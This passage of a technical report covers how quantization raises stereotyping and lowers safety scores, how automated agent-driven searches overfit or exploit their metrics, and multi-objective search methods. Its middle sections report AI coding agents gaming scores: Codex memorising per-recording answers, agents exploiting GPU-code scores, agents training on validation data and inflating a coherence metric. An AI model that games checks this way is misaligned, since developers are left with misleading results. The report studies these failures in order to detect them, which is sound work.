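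They then took the questions to which a model had never given a stereotyped answer at 16 bits, and measured the share that received at least one after compression. The table compares this share with the rise in perplexity.

| Model | Perplexity rise, 4 bits | New stereotyping, 4 bits | Perplexity rise, 3 bits | New stereotyping, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | **2.2%** | 27.5% | **6.0%** |
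| Mistral-7B | **2.8%** | 5.6% | **10.2%** | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.5% | 3.4% | 83.3% | 21.1% |

Mistral-7B had the smallest rise in perplexity at both 4 and 3 bits. But it also had the most new stereotyping at 4 bits, and nearly three times as much as Qwen2.5-7B at 3 bits. A developer concerned about bias would have chosen the wrong model by picking the one with the smallest rise in perplexity.

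More answers got worse than better when the models were compressed from 16 bits to 3, and the average share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. The share of replies that correctly identified a question as having no answer fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Some answers did improve, as questions that had almost always received stereotyped answers at 16 bits received them less often at 3 bits.

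The counts of new stereotyping include some chance variation. The models generated text partly at random, so a question with no stereotyped answers in five attempts could get one in the next five even without compression. At 8 bits, only 0.1% to 0.9% of questions changed this way, which suggests that chance explains little of the result at 3 bits. The low rate also means that 8-bit compression did almost no measurable harm on this test.

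### Adding behaviour to the compression objective

Quantization methods are usually designed to keep the compressed model's output close to the original's on average. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) also aim to keep the compressed model away from the behaviour it had before safety training. Their method, contrastive alignment quantization, needs both the base model and the fine-tuned model being compressed as references.

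Before rounding, the method rescales and rotates the weights in a way that leaves the full-precision model's output unchanged but affects how much rounding will distort it. It chooses this transformation by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,p_{\text{comp}}) - \alpha\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{comp}})$$

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and p_comp is the compressed model's probabilities. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigns the highest probability, and makes the compressed model more like the fine-tuned one. The second covers the 500 tokens on which the two reference models differ most, and makes the compressed model less like the base model. If the base model would begin its reply with "Sure" and the fine-tuned one with "Sorry", both terms favour "Sorry". The constant α, which the team set to 0.75, controls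 the strength of the second term.

The test of the method used 4 bits for both the weights and the intermediate results of the calculation, which is harder than rounding the weights alone. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The safety score is accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safe behaviour.

| Version | Perplexity (lower is better) | Average on 11 general tasks | Safety score |
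|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 16 bits | **6.14** | 67.2 | 50.3 |
| Fine-tuned model, 16 bits | 7.23 | **68.0** | **62.6** |
| Fine-tuned, best standard method, 4 bits | 8.29 | 65.3 | 57.5 |
| Fine-tuned, contrastive method, 4 bits | 8.41 | 65.5 | 60.1 |

Standard compression lowered the safety score by 5.1 points, and the contrastive method recovered about half of that loss. Ranking by perplexity gets the safety order wrong twice. Perplexity is better for the base model than for the safer fine-tuned one, and slightly better for the standard method than for the contrastive one.

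The size of the gain is uncertain. The team tried several values of α and several numbers of tokens on this same model, and reported the combination with the best SafetyBench score. The scores did not change smoothly with either setting, so some of the 2.6-point advantage may be luck. The gains were smaller on two other models, at 0.8 points for LLaMA2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. The method adds little time, taking about 26 minutes for LLaMA2-7B compared with 22 for the standard method. A developer who has both reference models could reasonably try it, but would still have to test the result.

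### Testing the compressed model

Models should be tested after compression, in the format and with the settings that users will get, because compression affects some models more than others and can change which one is best. In Twagirayezu and Mitra's study, Llama3-Med42-8B scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B on MedQA at 16 bits (61.0% to 59.6%) but lower at 4 bits (56.9% to 58.9%). Both gaps could be due to chance, but a developer who had dropped Qwen2.5-7B before compression would not have seen that it scored higher at 4 bits.

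Several versions of one model can be separate candidates. A 32-billion-weight model at 4 bits needs about as much memory for its weights as an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits, and only a test can show which is better for a given use. To limit the work, a developer can first drop the versions that don't fit in memory or miss the latency target, then run accuracy and behaviour tests on every remaining version. A version with good accuracy after compression still needs the safety tests.

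Comparing each compressed model with its original question by question reveals changes that don't appear in average accuracy. If b answers went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right on a test of n questions, accuracy changed by (c - b)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. In the earlier example, where 50 answers became wrong and 45 became right, accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 1 point, so the average gives no evidence of harm. The 50 answers that became wrong still need reading, in case they all concern the same kind of request.

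## What automated search does to a single score

A proxy that ranks past candidates well can still fail once software searches for candidates that score highly on it. The search tries many changes and keeps whichever score best, so errors in the score affect what it keeps. Three kinds of error can make the winner look better than it is.

| Failure | Why the winner's score is misleading | Check that reveals it |
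|---|---|---|
| Selecting lucky noise | The winning run happened to go well | Train the winner again with new random seeds |
| Overfitting a reused validation set | The search found changes that suit those particular examples | Score the winner on examples that the search never used |
| Exploiting the metric | The score rises for reasons unrelated to the purpose of the search | Measure the purpose in another way |

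A developer needs all three checks. For example, a model that exploits the metric will probably score just as well with a new seed and on new examples.

### The best of 100 candidates

Suppose that proxy and target scores are jointly normal with a correlation of .5, and measure both in standard deviations from their means. As in the earlier estimate of regret, a candidate's expected target score is its proxy score multiplied by the correlation. The best of 100 candidates has a proxy score of about 2.5, so its expected target score is about 1.25. A developer who took the proxy at face value would get, on average, half the gain they anticipated, but the chosen candidate's expected target score is still well above average. Searching for longer also helps, since the best of 10,000 candidates has an expected target score of 1.93.

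The result is worse if the relation between proxy and target breaks down at extreme scores. Suppose one candidate in a thousand exploits a flaw in the proxy, which raises its proxy score by 5 and lowers its target score by 3. The table shows the approximate average result of picking the candidate with the highest proxy score.

| Candidates searched | Proxy score of the winner, no flaw | Target score of the winner, no flaw | Target score of the winner, with the flaw |
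|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | -1.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | -2.2 |

A short search rarely includes a candidate that exploits the flaw. A search of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including one, and its winner is on average worse than a candidate picked at random. Searching more candidates than that makes the result even worse. Testing the proxy on 100 past candidates would probably not have revealed the flaw, because about 90% of such samples contain no candidate that exploits it.

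Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it was designed to measure once people optimise it. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to AI agents that improve software against a score. The two target columns in the table call for different responses, although the law is usually quoted as a single warning. If the only problem is noise, the developer can discount the winner's score and keep searching. But if the relation between the proxy and the target breaks down, as it does when developers overoptimise a reward model, the developer has to stop earlier or repair the proxy.

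### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, a loop in which an agent edits one training file to lower a small model's bits per byte. Each run takes five minutes on one GPU, so the agent can run about 12 experiments an hour.

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, explains that the fixed five-minute training time makes runs comparable whatever the agent changes. It also means the loop searches for the best model that a particular machine can train in that time. A larger model that would win after an hour can lose after five minutes, and a change that wins on one GPU may not win on another.

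VentureBeat reported that the agent ran 126 experiments in one overnight session and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. Karpathy then let an agent work for two days on a 12-layer model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these changes cut the time a 24-layer model needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

This is better evidence than the lower score on the small model, because both the model and the measurement were different. Matching GPT-2 means reaching its score on CORE, which combines 22 tests and is separate from the validation text that guided the search. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which records the fastest training runs for Karpathy's small language models, five runs of the improved version averaged 0.2690 on CORE, above GPT-2's 0.2565. The test covered the 20 changes as a group,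 so some may have contributed nothing. It also covered only pre-training, so it doesn't show whether the new model would be a better starting point for fine-tuning.

Settings found on a small model don't always suit a larger one. An earlier entry on the same leaderboard raised the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, from half a million tokens to a million. The old value came from tuning a 12-layer model, and a 26-layer model did better with the larger batch.

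Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, tested the five-minute limit more directly by training 20 randomly chosen architectures for five minutes and again for two hours. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of .54. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, five minutes of training would put about 69% of pairs in the same order as two hours would. That is enough to find large improvements but not to choose between architectures with similar scores. The models were trained on strings of characters that describe molecules, so the correlation could be higher or lower for text.

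Wijaya also compared an agent that could change anything in the training file with one restricted to settings such as the learning rate. On English text, the unrestricted agent did better, and changes to the architecture accounted for 81% of its improvement. On molecules, the restricted agent did better, with an average best score of 0.581 bits per byte against 0.586. The default architecture was probably close to the best for such simple data, so the unrestricted agent spent many trials on changes that could not help.

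Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that some critics considered autoresearch a rediscovery of AutoML. Karpathy replied that older architecture search was far weaker than his agent, which writes arbitrary code and learns from its previous experiments. The freedom to write arbitrary code makes more improvements possible, but it also gives the agent more ways to raise the score without improving the model.

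### Luck between identical runs

Training the same model twice gives slightly different results. For a record in March 2026, the nanochat project ran the same training command seven times. The CORE scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677 and averaged 0.2571. Four of the seven runs beat GPT-2.

These seven scores have a standard deviation of about 0.005. If a search tried 100 useless changes and scored each once, the best would appear to raise CORE by about 0.013. The 20 real improvements that Karpathy's agent found raised the average by 0.012 between that record and the next, and the new model also trained for less time. In a search that relied on single CORE scores, a useless change could therefore appear to raise CORE as much as those 20 combined.

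Noise can also make a search reject good changes. If the loop had kept the lucky score of 0.2677 as its record, a later change that raised the true average to 0.265 would beat that record only about 30% of the time. Even a search in which no change had any effect would report progress. The first of n equally good runs is the best so far, the second has a one in two chance of beating it, the third a one in three chance, and so on. The expected number of new records after a baseline run and T further runs is therefore

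$$\sum_{k=2}^{T+1}\frac{1}{k}$$

which is about six for 700 runs. Karpathy's agent kept about 20 changes, so luck of this kind is unlikely to explain all of them.

Bits per byte varies less than CORE between runs, which is one reason to search on it, but small gains can still be due to chance. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (Thomas, 2026) examines how much of the improvement from several changes to a small language model was noise. One change had improved the model by 0.3%, and even the best, a learning rate schedule, by only 2%. Thomas trained seven more models and found that the initial weights mattered quite a lot, while randomness during training had little effect when the initial weights were the same.

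Using the same random seed for every run doesn't fully solve the problem, because changing the architecture usually changes the initial weights too. The agent can also optimise the seed itself. In a Hacker News thread started by simonpure, a reader pointed out that the last improvement in autoresearch's published plot came from changing the seed from 42 to 137. The same seed did not help in a later session. A developer who planned to keep that exact small model could reasonably accept the gain from a lucky seed, but it would not help in training a larger model.

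### Memorising the answers

A search that uses the same validation examples many times can also select changes that suit those particular examples. One user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. Karpathy's agent saw only a score for each run, so it could adapt to the examples only gradually. An agent that can see the correct answers can adapt much faster.

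Askarbekuly and colleagues gave two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a real task from an app for people memorising the Quran. The agents had to write a program that used an imperfect automatic transcript of a recitation to identify the verses, then divided the transcript by verse. The data came from 258 recordings. The score was the sum of three kinds of error, and an empty program scored 2.0. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments.

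Codex's programs averaged 0.007 and Claude's averaged 0.078, where lower is better. Much of Codex's lead came from memorisation. Its programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers, mostly answers for individual recordings, while Claude's contained none. Two of Codex's programs scored better than the official answers, which were inconsistent on two recordings and scored about 0.008 when the team submitted them. Scoring better than the official answers is a warning sign, and a search can check for it automatically.

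In a second study, the team kept some recordings for a final test, told the agents about them, stopped showing expected answers in error reports, and isolated the runs from each other. The memorisation disappeared. On the held-out recordings, Codex still made fewer errors in identifying and dividing verses (0.085 against 0.121), but it wrongly accepted one recording that was not a recitation. Codex's lead was partly real, but the first study had greatly exaggerated it. The team made all four changes at once, so the study doesn't show which of them stopped the memorisation. Three runs of each agent are also too few to support a general ranking.

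### The gap on MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests how well agents do machine-learning work by entering them in past competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent normally submits the solution that scored best on its validation data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which agents had produced better solutions than the ones they submitted. Choosing the submission by its test score instead raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

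This gap overstates how much validation scores overfit. Choosing by test score selects solutions that were lucky on the test set, and medals are then awarded using the same test set, so some gap would remain even if the validation data were completely fresh. No real agent could choose by test score, so the gap is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that noise explains most of the remaining problem. In earlier systems, agents split the data themselves, calculated their own scores and reported them to the search. An easy split could make a poor solution look good, and a bug in the scoring code could produce a perfect score that no later solution would beat. The team instead split the data once, hid the answers, and scored every solution with the same outside program.

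The table shows the average percentile that agents reached on 30 competitions, where 100 would mean first place.

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents scored their own solutions | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden evaluation | **71.8** | **76.0** |

With the fixed evaluation, test results kept improving as the search went on. Choosing the final solution by the score that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on a separate set of examples. If the search had badly overfitted its own data, choosing by the separate set would have worked clearly better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues caution that overfitting could still become a problem when agents have more computing power.

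### Evidence that ordinary searches overfit little

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews older evidence for the same conclusion. When researchers built new test sets for two widely used image benchmarks, models scored lower than on the old sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over to the new ones. A study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions found little sign of substantial overfitting to the public leaderboard. However, a large reanalysis of hyperparameter searches found that overfitting was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the search selected settings worse than the defaults.

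The team's explanation is that successful strategies are short. A list of familiar choices, such as an optimizer, a batch size and a number of layers, is too short to hold details of thousands of validation examples. To test this, they let Claude agents search for good models on eight datasets for tasks including language modelling, image recognition and reward modelling. A second agent summarised each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent, which had the training data but neither the validation data nor the original code, had to rebuild the model from this summary.

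The rebuilt models came within 5% of the originals, or beat them, at 38 of 41 points where the search had found an improvement. With an empty summary, the agents did no better than the first model in the search, so the few tokens carried the useful information. In one case, an agent had designed a 12-layer language model with about 30 non-default choices. Summaries of 16 tokens were enough to match it, but the batch size and two other settings didn't fit in 8 tokens, and the results got much worse.

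The test can also detect overfitting. The team gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Some agents then trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 points, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unused data. Agents working from a summary of up to 128 tokens could not reproduce any of these 38 results, and failed on 6 of the other 64. A developer can check a suspicious result the same way, by asking a fresh agent to reproduce it from a short description.

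### The ladder mechanism

A developer can also limit what the search learns about the validation set. The version of the ladder mechanism that Bertran and colleagues used works as follows:

1. The agent submits a trained model.
2. A separate program scores it on the validation set and compares it with the best model so far.
3. The agent learns only whether the model improved on the best one. It never sees the score.
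4. The search stops after a fixed number of submissions or improvements.

On all eight datasets, agents with this one-bit feedback did as well on unused data as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. The team suggests that the agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

One-bit feedback also makes it possible to limit how far validation accuracy can differ from true accuracy. If the training data and random seeds stay fixed, the sequence of answers determines everything the agent does. The first submission always counts as an improvement. With at most T submissions, the other improvements up to the j-th can therefore fall in at most

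$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

different patterns, each of which leads to one model. For a single model chosen without looking at n validation examples, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Multiplying this by the number of patterns covers every model that the search could have reached. Setting the result equal to an acceptable risk δ_j and solving for ε gives the margin of error:

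$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

Suppose the search has 5,000 validation examples and allows up to 50 submissions and seven improvements. A total risk of 5% is split equally among the seven improvements. The margin is then 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. There are about 14 million ways to reach the seventh improvement, but the margin only doubles because it depends on the logarithm of that number. Four times as many examples would halve the margin.

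A tighter calculation for accuracy reduced the margins in the experiments to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The actual scores on validation and unused data differed by at most 1.9 points. Margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points can confirm a large improvement over the first model, but are often too wide to confirm the last small gain in a long search.

The guarantee covers less than the experiments do. It requires each example's score to lie between 0 and 1, as accuracy does, so it doesn't cover bits per byte, which has no upper limit. It applies to the trained model that the search found, not to a new model trained with the same settings. It also assumes that the agent learns about the validation data only through the ladder. This assumption fails if the agent's underlying language model saw those examples during training.

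### When the metric is wrong

The ladder guards against overfitting the data, but it can't detect a badly chosen metric. If a change raises the score on every possible validation set but makes the product worse, the ladder will correctly report an improvement each time.

Amazon's book recommendation team found such a change. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments with two systems that followed Karpathy's approach. The study concerns embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent books, rather than language models, but a search could exploit its score in the same way with any kind of model.

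One of the systems sorted millions of books into a hierarchy. It gave each book a sequence of codes, so books that shared the first code formed a broad group, and books that shared the first two formed a narrower one. The main metric was weighted coherence, based on the average similarity of books within groups at the first three levels:

$$\text{weighted coherence} = 0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3$$

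The agent found it could raise this score by enlarging the codebook, the set of codes available at each level. More codes make smaller groups, and the books in a smaller group tend to be more alike. If a million books are spread evenly, 64 codes at each level produce about 262,000 groups at the third level, with roughly four books in each. With 256 codes, there are nearly 17 million possible groups, so most books end up alone. The deeper levels of Amazon's system also broke up into single-book groups, which made the hierarchy useless for browsing.

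The team then limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the groups were usable. It also set three criteria for a good result: weighted coherence, how consistently groups matched genres, and median group size. The system never met all three at once in 15 runs and more than 150 experiments. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the criteria conflict and that further tuning would not solve this, though a failed search can't prove that no solution exists. The agent never flagged that the targets might be unachievable. A search on several objectives would at least have shown the trade-offs between the criteria.

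The study calls this failure metric fixation and reports that the search more than doubled the weighted coherence of a hand-tuned version. That figure is hard to interpret because it uses the same metric that the agent had learned to inflate. The other system optimised a single score, the share of customers' next purchases that appeared among six recommendations. Chandran and colleagues write that it could not show metric fixation because it had no competing metric. But without a second measurement, the team would also have been less likely to notice the problem.

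Neither of Bertran and colleagues' tests would have caught the larger codebook. The strategy can be described in a few words, and a fresh agent given that description could reproduce the higher score on new books. Short strategies generalise well to new data, even when they inflate a bad metric.

Automated search can make agents less likely to exploit a metric. Srikanth and colleagues ran a search that used hidden scores to decide which version of a research agent to keep. During the search, the share of cases in which agents exploited the score on a separate group of tasks about writing fast GPU code fell from 55% to 32%, although the search had not selected for less exploitation.

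The improvements the search kept also carried over to four outside benchmarks, where the final agent matched or beat one engineers had developed over two years. But the search's ranking was imperfect, since a version from about halfway through the run did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

### Running a search on one score

Before the search starts, a developer can estimate the noise in the score by training the unchanged baseline several times. The search can then require each change to beat the current best by a margin, as Amazon's single-score system did. If the noise is normally distributed and the developer knows the baseline's average well, a margin of three standard deviations would let through about one in 700 useless changes. A wide margin also rejects small real improvements, which may be worth testing as a group.

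Changes that pass the margin need new runs with different seeds, since the search partly selects for lucky runs. Repeating each of 20 changes five times adds 100 runs to a search of 700. The average of the new runs estimates the real gain without this selection effect, unless the developer reports only the changes that did well again.

The developer should not use the holdout set until they have chosen a winner, because each time its result influences a further choice, it becomes a little more like a second validation set. The final test should also use the intended model size, training time and later training stages. Karpathy suggests promoting only the most promising ideas at each model size to a larger one, which reduces the compute needed for testing.

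To catch an exploited metric, someone has to read the changes and explain why each should help with the target task. A seed change, a list of stored answers and a codebook that leaves every book in its own group are easy to recognise in the code, even when they can't be detected from the score.

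## Searching for models on several objectives at once

An automated search can record several metrics, such as error rate, cost and refusals of dangerous requests, and return the candidates with the best trade-offs between them, instead of combining them into one score. Amazon's team could have done this with its three conflicting criteria. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) survey the methods for such searches in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, and argue that it is often unclear how to weigh objectives before seeing the alternatives.

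### Dominance and the Pareto front

Let c₁(x), …, c_m(x) be candidate x's scores on m objectives, all arranged so that lower is better. Accuracy becomes error rate, for example. Candidate x dominates candidate x′ if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$x \prec x' \iff c_i(x) \le c_i(x') \text{ for all } i, \text{ and } c_j(x) < c_j(x') \text{ for some } j$$

The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. In this invented example, 0 is the best score in each column and 1 is the worst.

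| Candidate | Error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.8 |

B dominates D because it makes fewer errors and costs less. A, B and C don't dominate each other, so they form the front. If error and cost are all that matter, a developer can drop D without deciding how to trade accuracy against cost. But dropping D could be a mistake if it refuses dangerous requests more reliably than B and the search doesn't measure refusals.

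Adding objectives makes dominance less useful, because a candidate needs only one advantage over each rival to stay on the front. For example, the last of the four Olmo 3 checkpoints at the start of this report dominates the other three on competition mathematics and exact instructions alone. But when all five tests are included, none of the four dominates another, so all of them are on the front, including the first checkpoint, which is not the best on any test.

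The Pareto front grows quickly as objectives are added. If 100 candidates have random scores that are independent across objectives, about 5 are on the front with two objectives, 14 with three, 28 with four and 44 with five. The front is smaller when objectives tend to improve together and larger when they conflict. A developer can keep it manageable by dropping measures that nearly duplicate others and turning some objectives into minimum requirements.

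### Weighted sums and the Chebyshev rule

Scalarisation combines the objectives into one number, so that any ordinary search method can optimise it. The most common form is a weighted sum:

$$\min_x \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

With two weights that add up to 1, A scores w₂, C scores w₁ and B scores 0.6. One of the weights is always 0.5 or less, so A or C always beats B, and no choice of weights will select B even though it is on the front. On a graph of error against cost, B lies above the straight line joining A and C, and a weighted sum can't select a candidate above such a line.

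The Chebyshev rule looks only at each candidate's worst weighted shortfall from the ideal point z*, which combines the best value found for each objective:

$$\min_x \max_i\; w_i\,|c_i(x) - z_i^*|$$

Here the ideal point is (0, 0). With equal weights, A and C score 0.5 and B scores 0.3, so the rule selects B. It still selects B whenever the weight on error is between 0.375 and 0.625. Every candidate on a front is the best choice under this rule for some set of weights.

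Missing B is acceptable if the developer knows how much money each failure costs, because a model's total cost is then a weighted sum and either A or C is the cheapest choice. It is a problem when the weights are guesses, because the developer sees only the extremes and never learns that a compromise existed.

A search can also rank by a combined score without hiding the separate scores. *MoMHa* (2026) describes an agent that improves a harness, the prompts and code around a language model. The search ranks harnesses by a combination of accuracy, safety and token use, but the agent can read all three scores for every example. Its instructions are to find the 20% of examples that use 80% of the tokens, which a combined score alone would not show, and then work out which step of the harness is responsible.

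### Hypervolume

A search that returns a set of candidates needs a way to compare the quality of sets. The usual measure is hypervolume, the size of the region that the set dominates, bounded by a reference point that is worse than any acceptable candidate. With two objectives, each candidate dominates a rectangle between itself and the reference point, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together.

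With a reference point of (1.1, 1.1), A's rectangle measures 1.1 by 0.1, B's 0.5 by 0.5 and C's 0.1 by 1.1. Their areas are 0.11, 0.25 and 0.11. Counting overlaps only once, the total is 0.37. Without B it would be 0.21, so B contributes 0.16. D adds nothing because B dominates every point D dominates.

If every candidate in set A is matched or beaten by a candidate in set B, and the two sets differ, B has the larger hypervolume. When each set has a candidate that the other doesn't match or beat, which one has the larger hypervolume can depend on the reference point. The table shows, for each candidate, how much hypervolume would be lost if the search dropped it.

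| Reference point | Total | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.37 | 0.06 | **0.16** | 0.06 |
| (2, 2) | 3.16 | **0.60** | 0.16 | **0.60** |

A distant reference point favours extreme candidates. A search that can keep only two candidates would keep B and one of the others under the first reference point, but A and C under the second.

The units can matter too. SMS-EGO, a search method based on hypervolume, puts the reference point one unit beyond the worst value on the front for each objective, which gives (2, 2) here. If someone converts the costs from dollars to cents, the reference point becomes (2, 101), and the contributions of A, B and C become 0.6, 16 and 60. A is now dropped first, although the models are the same.

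Karl and colleagues recommend rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1. This is easy for accuracy, which has known limits, but harder for latency or energy use, where the search has to estimate the limits from the candidates it has tested. One bad candidate can distort the estimate. If most models respond in one to three seconds and one takes 100, most models fall within about 2% of the scale, and the differences in their latency hardly affect the search. Setting the reference point at the worst cost and latency the developer would accept avoids this, and means the hypervolume counts only acceptable trade-offs.

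### Constraints

The simplest method optimises one objective and sets limits on the rest:

$$\min_x c_1(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_2(x) \le \varepsilon_2,\;\dots,\;c_m(x) \le \varepsilon_m$$

If error is the objective and cost must not exceed 0.7, the search returns B. This method suits fixed requirements, such as the memory of the machine that will run the model. It also saves work when a limit is easy to check. *InferOpt* (2026), which searches for ways to run a model with fewer resources, rejects candidates that exceed the budget before testing their quality. In one of its searches, a candidate is a list of 28 numbers, each giving the share of stored context that one layer of the model keeps.

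A limit chosen without knowing the alternatives can exclude a good candidate by a small margin. With a cost limit of 0.59, the search would reject B for being 0.01 over the limit and return C, which has the highest error. Repeating the search with several limits can reduce this risk and also traces out the front, but each repetition may need new training runs.

During fine-tuning, *DynaMiCS* adjusts how much of the training data comes from each field, to improve the model in a target field while keeping its losses in other fields below set limits. It improved the model more in the target field than fixed mixtures did, met more of the limits, and used less computation. Because the limits apply to loss, they don't guarantee that the model's behaviour in the other fields stays the same.

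### Random weights with ParEGO

ParEGO is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past trials to decide what to test next. This model, called a surrogate, predicts an untested candidate's score and how uncertain the prediction is. ParEGO works as follows:

1. Test a varied set of starting candidates and rescale their scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Draw a set of weights at random from an evenly spaced list.
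3. Combine each tested candidate's scores into one number with the Chebyshev rule, plus a small multiple of the weighted sum.
4. Fit a surrogate to these numbers and find the candidate with the highest expected improvement over the best so far.
5. Test that candidate, then return to step 2 with new weights.

The small extra term in step 3 breaks ties. Without it, a candidate at (0.6, 0.4) would tie with B under the Chebyshev rule with equal weights, even though the candidate dominates B.

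ParEGO fits only one surrogate at a time and can use existing software for single-objective search. A developer who cares most about accuracy can limit the weights on the other objectives. But evenly spaced weights don't necessarily produce evenly spaced candidates, and the number of weight combinations grows quickly with the number of objectives. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives and 286 for four, so a search of 50 trials over four objectives would leave most combinations untried.

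### Expected hypervolume improvement

Another kind of Bayesian optimisation fits a separate surrogate to each objective and tests the candidate with the largest expected increase in hypervolume. For example, a search might have the front A, B and C, the reference point (1.1, 1.1), and two untested candidates, E and F. The surrogates predict with near certainty that E will land at (0.55, 0.55), which would add 0.0425. F has an even chance of landing at (0.3, 0.7), which would add 0.09, or of adding nothing. F's expected gain is 0.045, larger than E's, so the search tests F first.

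This approach automatically looks for gaps in the front without using weights. However, it needs a reference point, and calculating the expected gain takes much more computation as the number of objectives grows. The basic version also treats every measured score as exact, so one lucky result can make the search avoid a promising region. A version for noisy scores averages over the possible true scores of the candidates already tested.

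### Evolutionary sorting with NSGA-II

NSGA-II keeps a population of candidates and improves it over many rounds. In each round, it creates new candidates by combining the settings of good ones and making random changes. It tests the new candidates, then decides which of all the candidates to keep. To do this, it first sorts them into ranks. The front gets rank one, the front of what remains gets rank two, and so on. In the example, A, B and C have rank one and D has rank two.

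Within a rank, NSGA-II prefers the best candidate on each objective, then those farthest from their neighbours. If only two of the four could survive, it would keep A and C. This preference stops the population from clustering in one part of the front.

Evolutionary methods can handle awkward sets of options, such as several models that each have their own settings. They also produce candidates in batches, so a developer with many GPUs can test them at the same time. Their main drawback is that they need many tests. NSGA-II also works poorly with many objectives, because when nearly every candidate has rank one, the ranks no longer show which candidates to keep.

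### Stopping weak candidates early

Any of these methods can use multi-fidelity search to reduce computation. With several objectives, the search can select candidates for further testing by drawing random weights for the objectives or by sorting the candidates into ranks, as NSGA-II does.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes 64 candidates on one-sixteenth of the data, the best 16 on a quarter and the best four on all of it. Each round uses as much computation as four full runs, so the whole search uses as much as 12 full runs instead of 64. Memory and speed usually don't depend on how long a model has trained, so the developer can measure them properly at the start. But early quality scores can be misleading, and the search may drop a model that improves slowly at first but would have become the best.

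### How the methods compare

The evidence does not favour one method for every problem. In the comparisons that Karl and colleagues review, ParEGO and SMS-EGO did better than a version of NSGA-II in one study, while another evolutionary method did about as well as SMS-EGO in a second. Random search, which tests random candidates and returns the front, beat ParEGO and SMS-EGO on a fairness task. In a larger study of 25 problems, expected hypervolume improvement sometimes failed to beat random search.

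Most of these studies used small models that train quickly, so they are weak evidence about which method is best for language models. Bayesian methods are a reasonable first choice when each test takes a lot of compute, because they tend to need fewer tests. Evolutionary methods are better suited to tests that take little compute and options that are complicated. Either way, a developer should check on a smaller version of the problem that the method beats random search with the same budget.

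### False members of the front

Noise can put candidates on the front that don't belong there. Suppose B is one percentage point more accurate than G and slightly cheaper, so B dominates G. If each accuracy measurement has a standard deviation of one point, G will appear more accurate about 24% of the time, and B will then no longer appear to dominate it. A search that tests hundreds of candidates like G will keep many of them by chance. It can also drop good candidates whose measured accuracy happened to be too low.

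Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this problem on a small credit-scoring task. They used random search to tune two kinds of classifier for precision and recall, took the front from validation data, and scored its members again on test data. Some members dominated others on the test data, so the team calculated two test hypervolumes. The optimistic one assumes a user happens to pick the members that hold up best, and the pessimistic one assumes the user picks those that hold up worst. These are the results for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

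| Candidates tested | Validation hypervolume | Optimistic test hypervolume | Pessimistic test hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | **0.606** |
| 500 | **0.656** | **0.638** | 0.572 |

As the search grew from 200 to 500 candidates, the validation result improved but the pessimistic test result got worse. A developer looking only at the validation front would have thought the longer search was safer. The experiment used one dataset and one way of splitting it, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. But language model tests are often just as noisy, so there is no reason to expect their fronts to avoid the problem.

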